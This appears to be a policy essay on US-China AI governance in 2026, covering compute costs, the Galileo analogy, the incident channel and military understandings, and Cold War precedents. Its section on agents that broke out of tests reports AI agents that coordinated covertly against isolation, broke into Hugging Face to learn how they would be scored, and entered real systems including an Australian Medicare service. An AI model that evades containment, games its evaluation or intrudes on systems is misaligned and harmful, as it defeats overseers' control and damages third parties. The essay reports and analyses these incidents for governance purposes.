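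Money is the first obstacle. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that each frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and a state that funds one model has to spend much more the next year to keep up. New power supplies also take years to build. Experienced researchers are scarce, and few governments can match what the leading companies pay them.

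The record so far supports this view. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and their companies made all 50 top-ranked models in an index from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. About 70 percent of the national projects in the index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Each European gigafactory would have less than a fifth as many chips as Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI.

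Because any given level of capability soon becomes cheap, Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a determined state can always build an older generation of model. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, for example, draws about 5 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what a frontier training cluster uses. If it also had a thirtieth of the compute, a model trained on it would be 13 to 16 months behind the frontier at the growth rates used earlier to measure the lead, even if its builders knew everything the leaders knew.

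That would be a usable model for most purposes, but K3.1 Pro was only three months behind in December 2026, and anyone could download it. A national model therefore makes most sense where foreign models perform poorly, such as in neglected languages, or where a government will not trust a model whose training it cannot inspect. Adapting an open model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, far less than training a new one.

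The strongest objection is that Chinese companies also started behind and had fewer chips than their American rivals, yet they came within months of the frontier. But they had a large pool of engineers, tens of thousands of chips and a huge domestic market. A group of rich countries might be able to assemble similar resources, but hardly any country could do it alone.

### What Galileo suggests

Woodward and Rogoyski use their comparison with satellite navigation to warn Washington. They think it should study why Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. They also think promises about AI are less credible than promises about GPS, because private companies own the models.

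Europe's Galileo navigation system is a more useful comparison than the Russian and Chinese systems. Russia and China were rivals of the United States and needed their own systems for their armed forces, so their decisions reveal little about how allies behave. European governments approved Galileo in 2002 over American objections, even though the United States had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal two years earlier. Allies have an even stronger motive for self-reliance in AI, because they have actually lost access.

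They are much less able to act on it. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, more than 14 years after its approval, and was still useful because the job of a navigation satellite had hardly changed. A language model that arrived even two years late would be competing with far better ones. Europe could also build and launch its own satellites, but it imports its AI chips. Galileo had cost roughly €10 billion by the time its first services began, about as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent every five days in the third quarter of 2026.

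Most modern phones use Europe's Galileo alongside GPS, so Galileo mainly improves accuracy and provides a backup. In AI, the nearest equivalent is a data centre that can run a stored open model when American models become unavailable, which Europe could afford and could have ready within a year or two. A backup may also make a supplier less inclined to cut anyone off. In 2007, while Galileo was being developed, the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would be unable to degrade the civilian signal, although it had other good reasons to drop a feature it no longer used.

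Galileo also shows a risk of pooling capacity. Britain helped pay for and build the system, but when it left the European Union it lost access to the secure signal meant for governments and armed forces. It spent two years studying a British alternative and gave up the idea in 2020.

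## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China, which build nearly all frontier AI, had agreed to hold regular talks and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. By the American account, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military action. None of these commitments limited what either country could build, and most of the details were still missing.

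### Contact before the summer of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) recount in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing. That November, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control. Neither government had proposed letting a computer order a nuclear strike, so the promise required little of them. The official talks then lapsed, but the agreement gave later negotiators a principle that both sides had already accepted.

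Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security between October 2019 and June 2026. They also produced three reports on terminology, but the two governments still used different names for the technology.

When Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, Xi listed AI as an area for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud and infectious diseases, according to Fortune (2025). During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to restart government talks on AI.

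### AI agents that broke out of their tests

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the talks a more concrete subject. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the break-in, apparently mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

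Other American developers soon reported similar accidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests. OpenAI also reported that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

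Such accidents are dangerous between rivals because the victim sees only an intrusion and may not learn for days that it came from a test. Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua researchers, had warned before the May summit that governments might mistake a system failure for a hostile act. By September, several intrusions had occurred that a foreign government could have misread this way.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each government to notify the other quickly of any serious incident involving its models. He also argued, in remarks reported by AsiaOne, that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. Chinese officials spoke in more general terms. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent its "misuse and abuse", according to Guangming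 Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang's phrase describes criminals using AI to hack more clearly than it describes an AI agent escaping from a test.

### Two versions of the September agreement

The negotiators worked on AI as part of their trade talks. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed economic issues and AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on the incident channel.

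Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. AI is the seventh of the eight items and takes up three sentences. The two countries will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

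The White House published nearly the same three sentences in a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The main difference is that the White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese ministry calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list includes no such agreement.

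An official who did not want to report an accident could later use the researchers' narrower meaning of "superintelligence" to argue that a channel for "SI incidents" does not cover ordinary AI agents.

The Chinese list also includes a promise by the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The promise does not mention AI, but it could matter as much as the AI channel if an escaped AI agent damaged a military network, because officers would be the first to decide whether the damage was an attack.

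ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contact was meant to make relations depend less on the two leaders personally. It is reasonable to hope that the AI dialogue will also depend less on them, although almost everything the public knows about it comes from leaders' meetings and Bessent's remarks.

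### What happened in Shenzhen

Before the next meeting, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had not publicly listed either subject.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

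The military understanding became public the next day, when Bessent described it on television in terms that differed in meaning. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

These versions would have very different effects. Some air-defence systems can identify and shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could approve each shot. The first version would seem to require a human decision every time, while the other two would let these systems keep working as they do now. The last version would require very little, since governments already have people decide whether to start a major operation. A commander could also meet it by approving an AI's plan after looking at it for 20 seconds.

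China has not confirmed any of the three versions. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it mentions no agreement about military decisions. Bessent may still have described a real agreement, since Xi's phrase is broad enough to include the armed forces and official Chinese summaries often leave things out. However, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

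Sun Chenghao, another of the Tsinghua researchers, had suggested a similar step in the June collection. He wanted the two countries to extend the 2024 principle on nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and to build on principles they already shared before attempting detailed military talks. Bessent's version is broader than Sun's because it covers all major military action. But Sun also wanted officials to break decisions about nuclear weapons into steps and identify where AI would be dangerous, and there is no sign that the two governments have begun to do this.

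It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. The promised date was "in November 2026" in the Chinese text and "by November 2026" in the American one. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date. The Korea Times thought the phrase probably referred to the leaders' own meeting, and Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If that meeting was the exchange, the governments kept their promise, although by Trump's account the two presidents did not define their terms. The promise could also have meant a session of experts and officials, but neither government's public account of Shenzhen mentions one.

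### Global rules and the United Nations

On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails with Xi, Trump told other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He accepted that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Endorsing guardrails with Xi is compatible with opposing global regulation if Trump objects mainly to rules that other countries help to write, because a private understanding with Xi lets him decide what it requires.

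China has argued for wider rules, and in July 2026 Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. That month, governments met in Geneva for the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly had set up in August 2025. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

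Every UN member, including dependent states, can take part in the UN dialogue, but it deals only with non-military uses of AI and cannot bind anyone. The American-Chinese dialogue is a better place to discuss military systems or an accident that a company wants to keep quiet, because only two countries are involved, but it leaves out most of the countries that could be harmed. Australia was the affected country when OpenAI's model entered the Medicare service, and nothing in the September texts would oblige the United States or China to warn a third country about such an intrusion.

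### The missing details

| Commitment | Who has confirmed it | What the governments have not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Both governments | Who takes part, how often they meet and what they must produce |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Who staffs it, which incidents count and what happens after an alert |
| Human involvement in major military action | Bessent, for the United States | Which actions count, what a human must do and how anyone could check |
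| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | What they are |

The incident channel is the most practical of these commitments, but it has gaps. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American bank during testing, someone at the company would have to notice, decide that the incident was serious and tell the Chinese government. An official there would have to decide whether it crossed the threshold for an alert, but the two countries have not published a threshold. The official would then need to reach an American who was on duty and could contact the bank.

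Even if the alert arrives in time, the bank still needs to know how to stop the agent, and the American government needs a reason to believe that the break-in was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident. The alert would be more convincing if it came with records of the test, such as the developer's instructions to the agent and a log of when it acted. But those records might reveal how capable the model was and how the company had built it.

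Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, suggested that the two countries could start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust might slow even this. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the two governments lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning, or a common understanding of how to respond. He thought that without these, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. He compared the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War.

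An alert could also create duties for both governments. The government that sends it might have to make the developer shut down the agent and help the victim repair its systems, while the government that receives it might have to delay any retaliation for a day or two. The public texts contain no such duties, so a government could fully meet its commitment with one telephone call.

China may also learn more from the channel than the United States does. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all publicly disclosed break-ins. If Chinese developers have had similar accidents, they have been less open about them. An American official could therefore complain that Washington was reporting its failures to a rival and hearing nothing in return. Without verification, nobody could tell whether China had no accidents or was hiding them.

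The military understanding would be even harder to verify. Whether a human takes part in a decision depends on software and the orders officers follow, and an army could change both in an afternoon. An inspector might be able to look at the procedures in peacetime, but would learn little about what officers would do in a war, when speed matters most. Sun and his colleagues acknowledge that verification and lack of trust already make it difficult for the two countries to discuss strategic weapons.

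### The American argument over slowing down

Neither the September texts nor the accounts of Shenzhen contain any limit on how fast either country may develop AI, though companies and politicians in the United States were arguing about such limits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that AI companies could discuss safety with each other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption. The companies did face legal risk. In September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

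OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some work on their own. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making sure that a model does what its developers intend). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed going much further, introducing a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law.

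The usual objection is that China would catch up. Trump made a version of it at the September summit, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported.

The measured lags give a rough idea of how much a pause would narrow the American lead. On 3 December, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the best publicly available American model. If every American developer had stopped all work for six weeks while Chinese developers carried on, the lag could have shrunk by up to 42 days, or nearly half. Anthropic's delay was much smaller. It affected one company, which continued its smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A delay this short does little to help China catch up or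 to give safety researchers more time.

A longer American pause may reduce the American lead by less than 42 days for every six weeks, for two reasons. First, unreleased models probably make the true lead longer than 93 days. Second, if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, they would have fewer new answers to learn from while American companies were paused. American officials say that distillation is the main reason China has narrowed the gap. If that is true, China would find it harder to overtake an American industry that had stopped releasing models.

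Even so, a one-year pause would be a serious risk for Washington unless China paused too, and each government would want to verify that the other had done so. The 2026 agreements provide no way to verify this, so they do not weaken the objection, but they do create a place where the two governments could discuss a joint pause.

### Why the two governments agreed

The break-ins are the most obvious explanation for the September agreement. In the race model, an accident makes rivals less hostile if both believe the same thing could happen to them, and two governments would want an incident channel after a summer of escaped agents. The Tsinghua researchers had argued for such cooperation before the accidents, describing the two countries as "co-risk bearers" that could not handle some dangers alone.

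The dates do not fit so well, since the agreement to hold talks and the invitation to Washington both came before the agents' break-ins. Trump made the invitation at a dinner on 14 May, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026). The summit would therefore have taken place even without the break-ins. Trump had also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), so it is hard to believe that he had become much more afraid of a disaster, although Bessent and other officials may have been more worried.

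The trade truce explains the timing better. Each step on AI came at a leaders' meeting that also dealt with tariffs, and the Treasury Secretary conducted the AI talks with China's chief trade negotiator. CSIS judged in May that Beijing wanted to prolong the truce and avoid new tariffs and export controls, partly because of economic problems at home. Trump wanted to keep relations friendly so that China would buy more American farm products and coal, and because American manufacturers needed Chinese rare earths. In September the two leaders extended the truce by only two months, so both still had a reason to show progress in Shenzhen, and they expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An agreement to talk about AI also gave them something to announce at a summit that had produced little else.

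The break-ins probably made an incident channel seem more useful and gave Bessent a good argument for it. Trade does not explain why the leaders chose the channel when they could have announced a joint research fund or another general statement about human control.

There is less evidence that domestic pressure led to the talks. The September announcement followed weeks of calls for stricter rules from prominent people in technology and politics, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). American voters were also due to elect a new Congress in early November. But Trump said at the same summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, which a president trying to reassure worried voters is unlikely to say. His own remark about minimum guardrails came on 19 November, after the election. Public concern may have made it easier for officials to propose the talks, but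 there is no good evidence that it forced Trump to accept them.

Agreement was also easier because neither government had to delay a model, open a data centre to inspectors or give up a weapon. The chip controls are the best evidence that the agreements had little effect on the rest of American policy. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent praised both the military understanding and the new limits on Chinese access to chips. Xi went ahead with the meeting despite the restrictions, which suggests that Beijing also wanted the truce more than it wanted to protest against them.

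## When a shock has led to agreement and when to escalation

The United States and the Soviet Union surprised and frightened each other several times during the Cold War, and enough records are now open to show what officials knew, what they feared and how fast they acted. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the Sputnik satellite launch of 1957 mostly led to more weapons. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 each led to new agreements within a year.

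### The Soviet bomb and Sputnik

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Five days later an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive dust in its filters, and on 23 September President Harry Truman announced the test to the world. Records collected by Burr (2009) show that American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The CIA repeated that estimate in a paper three days before Truman's announcement. American agents had learnt that a metal used in processing uranium was being produced in Soviet-occupied Germany, but the analysts had not taken this into account.

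Moscow had kept quiet about the test to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up, but they sped up anyway. In October 1949 the US Air Force judged that Soviet bombers could already reach the American north-west with atomic weapons, although the Soviet Union still had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951. On 31 January 1950, five months after the test, Truman announced that the United States would develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, according to a PBS timeline.

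In April, officials circulated NSC-68, a secret report calling for a huge increase in military spending. Truman's government had not yet approved it when North Korea invaded the South in June, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* adds that it had at first seemed likely to be forgotten. The report became policy only because of the war. However, the bomb had also helped cause the war by making Stalin confident enough to support the invasion.

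Truman had an alternative to building the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought American instruments would probably detect another country's test, as the weather plane had just detected the Soviet atomic test. But the United States had lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons, and the hydrogen bomb looked like the quickest way to regain its lead.

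The launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 surprised the public much more than the government. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2016) recounts that the CIA had judged in March that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite before the end of the year. President Dwight Eisenhower had chosen a slower American satellite programme in 1955, partly to keep it scientific and separate from the military's missiles. After the launch he told reporters that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air".

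After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, many Americans thought President Eisenhower was out of touch. A rocket that could launch a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and Senator Richard Russell said the Soviets now had "the ultimate weapon", according to NASA. Over the following year, the United States launched its own satellite, set up a military research agency, paid to train more scientists and engineers, and opened NASA, according to Scientific American. Many Americans also came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. Eisenhower was better informed than his critics, but he still had to respond to their alarm.

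Sputnik also established, without any negotiation, that satellites could pass over other countries. It crossed many countries' borders in orbit and none of them protested. Four days after the launch, a Pentagon official, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn", because the United States wanted to fly spy satellites over Soviet territory. Both countries later used such satellites to count each other's missiles, which made the arms treaties of the 1970s possible.

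### The hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and for 13 days the two governments were close to nuclear war. Messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive.

Both governments had suggested a faster link before the Cuban missile crisis. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States did so in April 1962 and the Soviet Union in July, but each as part of a plan for general disarmament. In December the United States proposed adopting such measures separately from disarmament. The two countries signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, eight months after the crisis. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used the link to prevent the Soviet Union from misunderstanding US fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

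The United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1955. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes the early proposals as propaganda. The Soviet one, for example, would also have closed every foreign military base. But fallout from the tests was frightening the public, and in 1958 both countries stopped testing while they negotiated. The talks stalled because the United States wanted to send inspectors to check for secret underground tests, and the Soviet Union thought they would spy.

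In September 1961 the United States and Britain proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union had just resumed testing and refused. After the Cuban missile crisis the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year, but Washington wanted more. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that President John F. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections were needed. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer, comparing the Americans to a cat that promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. He accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and the negotiators finished the treaty in ten days.

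This was close to what he had rejected in 1961. The crisis had frightened both leaders, and they had reopened discussions on a test ban in a series of private letters, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But the nuclear powers had also carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, so by the following summer both sides may have had less to lose by stopping atmospheric tests.

Kennedy also needed his generals' support for the treaty, and he won it by agreeing to escalate weapons development. He promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but weapons development continued through underground testing for three decades. Kimball and Boese add that once the most visible tests had stopped, the public put less pressure on governments to agree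 a complete ban.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that the authorities did not realise until that evening that the reactor itself had exploded. The Soviet government did not disclose the accident for nearly three days, while fallout spread across Europe.

On 14 May Gorbachev proposed an international system for reporting nuclear accidents. In the same speech he extended a Soviet pause in nuclear testing and invited the United States to join it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban*. He repeated both proposals in a letter to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which circulated it in 1986. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1986), the White House supported prompt reporting of accidents but objected to what it called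 Gorbachev's "unfounded charges" against the West. The United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

Experts wrote the text for the reporting system in July and August, and the IAEA adopted it on 26 September, exactly five months after the accident. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, calls this a speed record for an intergovernmental agreement. The agency's 1984 guidelines on reporting accidents, which the Soviet Union had helped to write, helped speed up the process.

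Governments also kept the duty to report narrow. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* applies only when radioactive material may cross a border and affect another state's safety. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the convention left out nuclear weapons, although the five countries that had them promised separately to report serious accidents. A country could also insist that others keep its information confidential. The Netherlands wanted countries to report any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant, but the conference postponed the proposal. It was also unclear whether the convention would have brought an earlier warning of the Chernobyl accident that April. A duty to report does little until officials know what has happened, and the head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on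 a failure to understand how serious the accident was.

### Five conditions for agreement

The agreements of 1963 and 1986 suggest that a deal is more likely under five conditions. First, both sides see themselves as exposed to the danger, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis and when fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders. Second, the remedy leaves their relative strength roughly unchanged, since a state that expects to end up weaker will resist. Third, each side can check that the other is complying. Fourth, they already have a channel for negotiation. Fifth, leaders can make the concession without serious political damage at home.

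A single shock can lead to several proposals, so the table scores each proposal separately. The scores are rough judgements. The two governments were not seriously negotiating over the proposals listed for Sputnik, R1 and Kimi K3. The table includes these to show what a deal would have required.

| Shock and proposal | Both exposed | Strength unchanged | Can be checked | Channel exists | Affordable at home | What happened |
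|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1949: no hydrogen bombs | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Both countries built them |
| Sputnik, 1957: limits on long-range missiles | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | More missiles and a space race |
| Cuba, 1962: hotline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed after 8 months |
| Cuba, 1962: ban on all tests except underground | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | At a price | Signed after 9 months |
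| Cuba, 1962: ban on all tests | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Chernobyl, 1986: accident reporting | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Adopted after 5 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986: ban on all tests | Partly | No | Disputed | Yes | No | The United States refused |
| R1, 2025: limits on training compute | No | No | Partly | No | No | Tighter chip controls, later relaxed |
| Mythos Preview, 2026: time for defenders before release | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Agreement to hold talks, then limits on access |
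| Kimi K3, 2026: shared safety tests for open models | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Threat of a ban, then narrower limits |
| Break-ins by AI agents, 2026: incident channel | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Agreed after 2 months |

The successes and failures divide perfectly by whether the proposal would have changed the states' relative strength. That fit is somewhat suspicious, because it is easy to decide after a proposal fails that it would have changed the balance. Comparing two proposals that followed the same shock gives better evidence. In both 1963 and 1986, that year's leaders considered one measure that left their weapons programmes alone and another that would have restricted them, and only the first succeeded.

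In 1963 the complete ban was also harder to check, so either condition could explain why it failed. The 1986 case is clearer because Gorbachev said a test ban should be subject to verification. In the late 1980s, American scientists set up instruments in the Soviet Union to detect underground tests. Doubts about cheating remained, but a Soviet refusal to allow checks was no longer the main obstacle.

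Shocks also seem to help governments finish agreements more than start them. The successful agreements all built on earlier work. Governments had discussed a hotline before Cuba and accident reporting before Chernobyl, and the idea of a test ban was already eight years old. The 2024 statement that humans should control nuclear weapons followed no comparable shock and took more than a year to negotiate, according to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) by Jake Sullivan, who was the US national security adviser during the negotiations. Sullivan explains that Beijing is sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and that Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere. The incident channel of September 2026 took only two months after the first break-in became known, but the two governments had already agreed in May to talk.

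### The cases that do not fit

The incident channel is an exception because neither government can check the other's reports. Checking matters most when a government would gain from cheating, as it would under a limit on training compute. It would gain little from hiding an accident. The rule that satellites may cross borders in orbit also needed no inspectors, because both countries wanted their own satellites to do so.

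The American decision to license sales of the H200 chip to China is harder to explain, because it gave China more computing power and no shared danger had prompted it. But a government that is also negotiating over trade can accept a loss in one area for a gain in another, which also helps explain the May agreement to hold AI talks. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little during the Cold War, so they had fewer opportunities for such exchanges. The five conditions therefore apply best to deals that cover only the dangerous technology.

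There are also good reasons to distrust this comparison. It covers only four shocks, which all involve nuclear weapons, rockets or reactors and are famous because of what followed. The cases were chosen with their outcomes known, and the five conditions were drawn from the same cases they are meant to explain. With that many conditions and so few cases, it would be hard not to find a pattern. The AI episodes are a weak test because they overlap and their results may still change.

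Luck also affects which crises can be cited as examples of agreement. Pruet and colleagues consider the early Cold War the closest historical parallel to AI, but point out that it involved "harrowing close calls and a great degree of luck". The Cuban missile crisis is an example of fear leading to agreement only because it didn't end in nuclear war.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, is a small further test of the condition that both sides must feel exposed. The IAEA had been trying to set up a worldwide system for reporting accidents, but had met resistance, apparently because the information was confidential or commercially sensitive. The accident helped the effort, and by 1983 the agency had opened a voluntary system to its members. No treaty followed, and Fischer found that the Soviet nuclear industry seemed to have learnt little from the accident,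 which fits the condition. All the developers that disclosed the break-ins of 2026 were American, so China could treat them as an American problem, as the Soviet Union apparently did with Three Mile Island.

### Leverage now or parity later

Some people think the United States should bargain while China still depends on American technology. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that was a runner-up in a contest, uses a framework from the political scientist William Norris to explain when economic pressure works. The state applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to find a substitute, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept.

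American tariffs failed these tests. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points, but total goods imports kept rising as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. AI may be different for now because only about two dozen organisations in the United States and China work at the frontier. The essay therefore recommends agreeing on rules before commercial networks become too large and complicated to control, and basing those rules on shared danger rather than American pressure.

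Chips are the clearest case of American leverage. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites estimates that the West's control over essential technology has a half-life of five to ten years. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the passage containing this figure, so it deserves some caution. But it is hard to dispute that this control is weakening, because Chinese companies have already trained a large model on domestic chips.

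The opposing argument is that a weaker state will not accept limits that keep it weak. China Books Review proposed that Washington use its lead to set some basic rules. These would include giving defenders time to prepare whenever a new model went well beyond existing ones, and China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. Yet it said serious talks about controlling AI were probably not possible until China had comparable models. It also warned that the further behind China thought it was, the more reason it would have to attempt sabotage.

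The historian Niall Ferguson accepts the history but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) writes that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on its nuclear forces until it had caught up with the United States. He thinks China should negotiate sooner because it is behind in AI and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. If it doesn't, he fears it might try to take control of Taiwan's chip industry before the United States can use its advantage. He wants the two countries to prevent models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as they try to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

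Ferguson explains well why a weaker state would want a deal, but less well why it would trust the stronger state to keep it. This is also a commitment problem, but here the stronger state's promise is in doubt. His proposal also depended on American companies having models that China did not. In June 2026 he wrote that this monopoly would last for at least six months, but it was gone by November, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

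The Soviet Union signed both agreements of 1963 when the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads, so not every agreement requires parity. But neither agreement limited the size of a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union's weakness also made inspections harder because, according to the JFK Library, inspectors might have exposed its exaggerated claims about how many weapons it could deliver. China might likewise refuse inspections of its data centres if they would reveal how few good chips it has. Parity therefore seems to matter most for agreements that limit a state's strength or require the state to reveal it.

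Norris's third test supports the same conclusion. American pressure might persuade China to make a small concession, such as reporting accidents, but probably not to stop developing AI, which Beijing sees as essential to its security. Washington can probably get accident reporting without threats, as it did in September 2026. Its leverage over chips would be more useful for winning a moderate concession, such as limits on what Chinese developers release, but a threat to cut off chip supplies works only if China believes that complying will keep them coming.

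### Whether China would keep an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg argue against any arms control for AI. They say China wants such agreements because it intends to cheat and because it is behind and would benefit if others slowed down. In their view, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party could let its own companies ignore the rules. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about but did not stop, and with what they call the Soviet Union's extremely poor record of keeping arms treaties.

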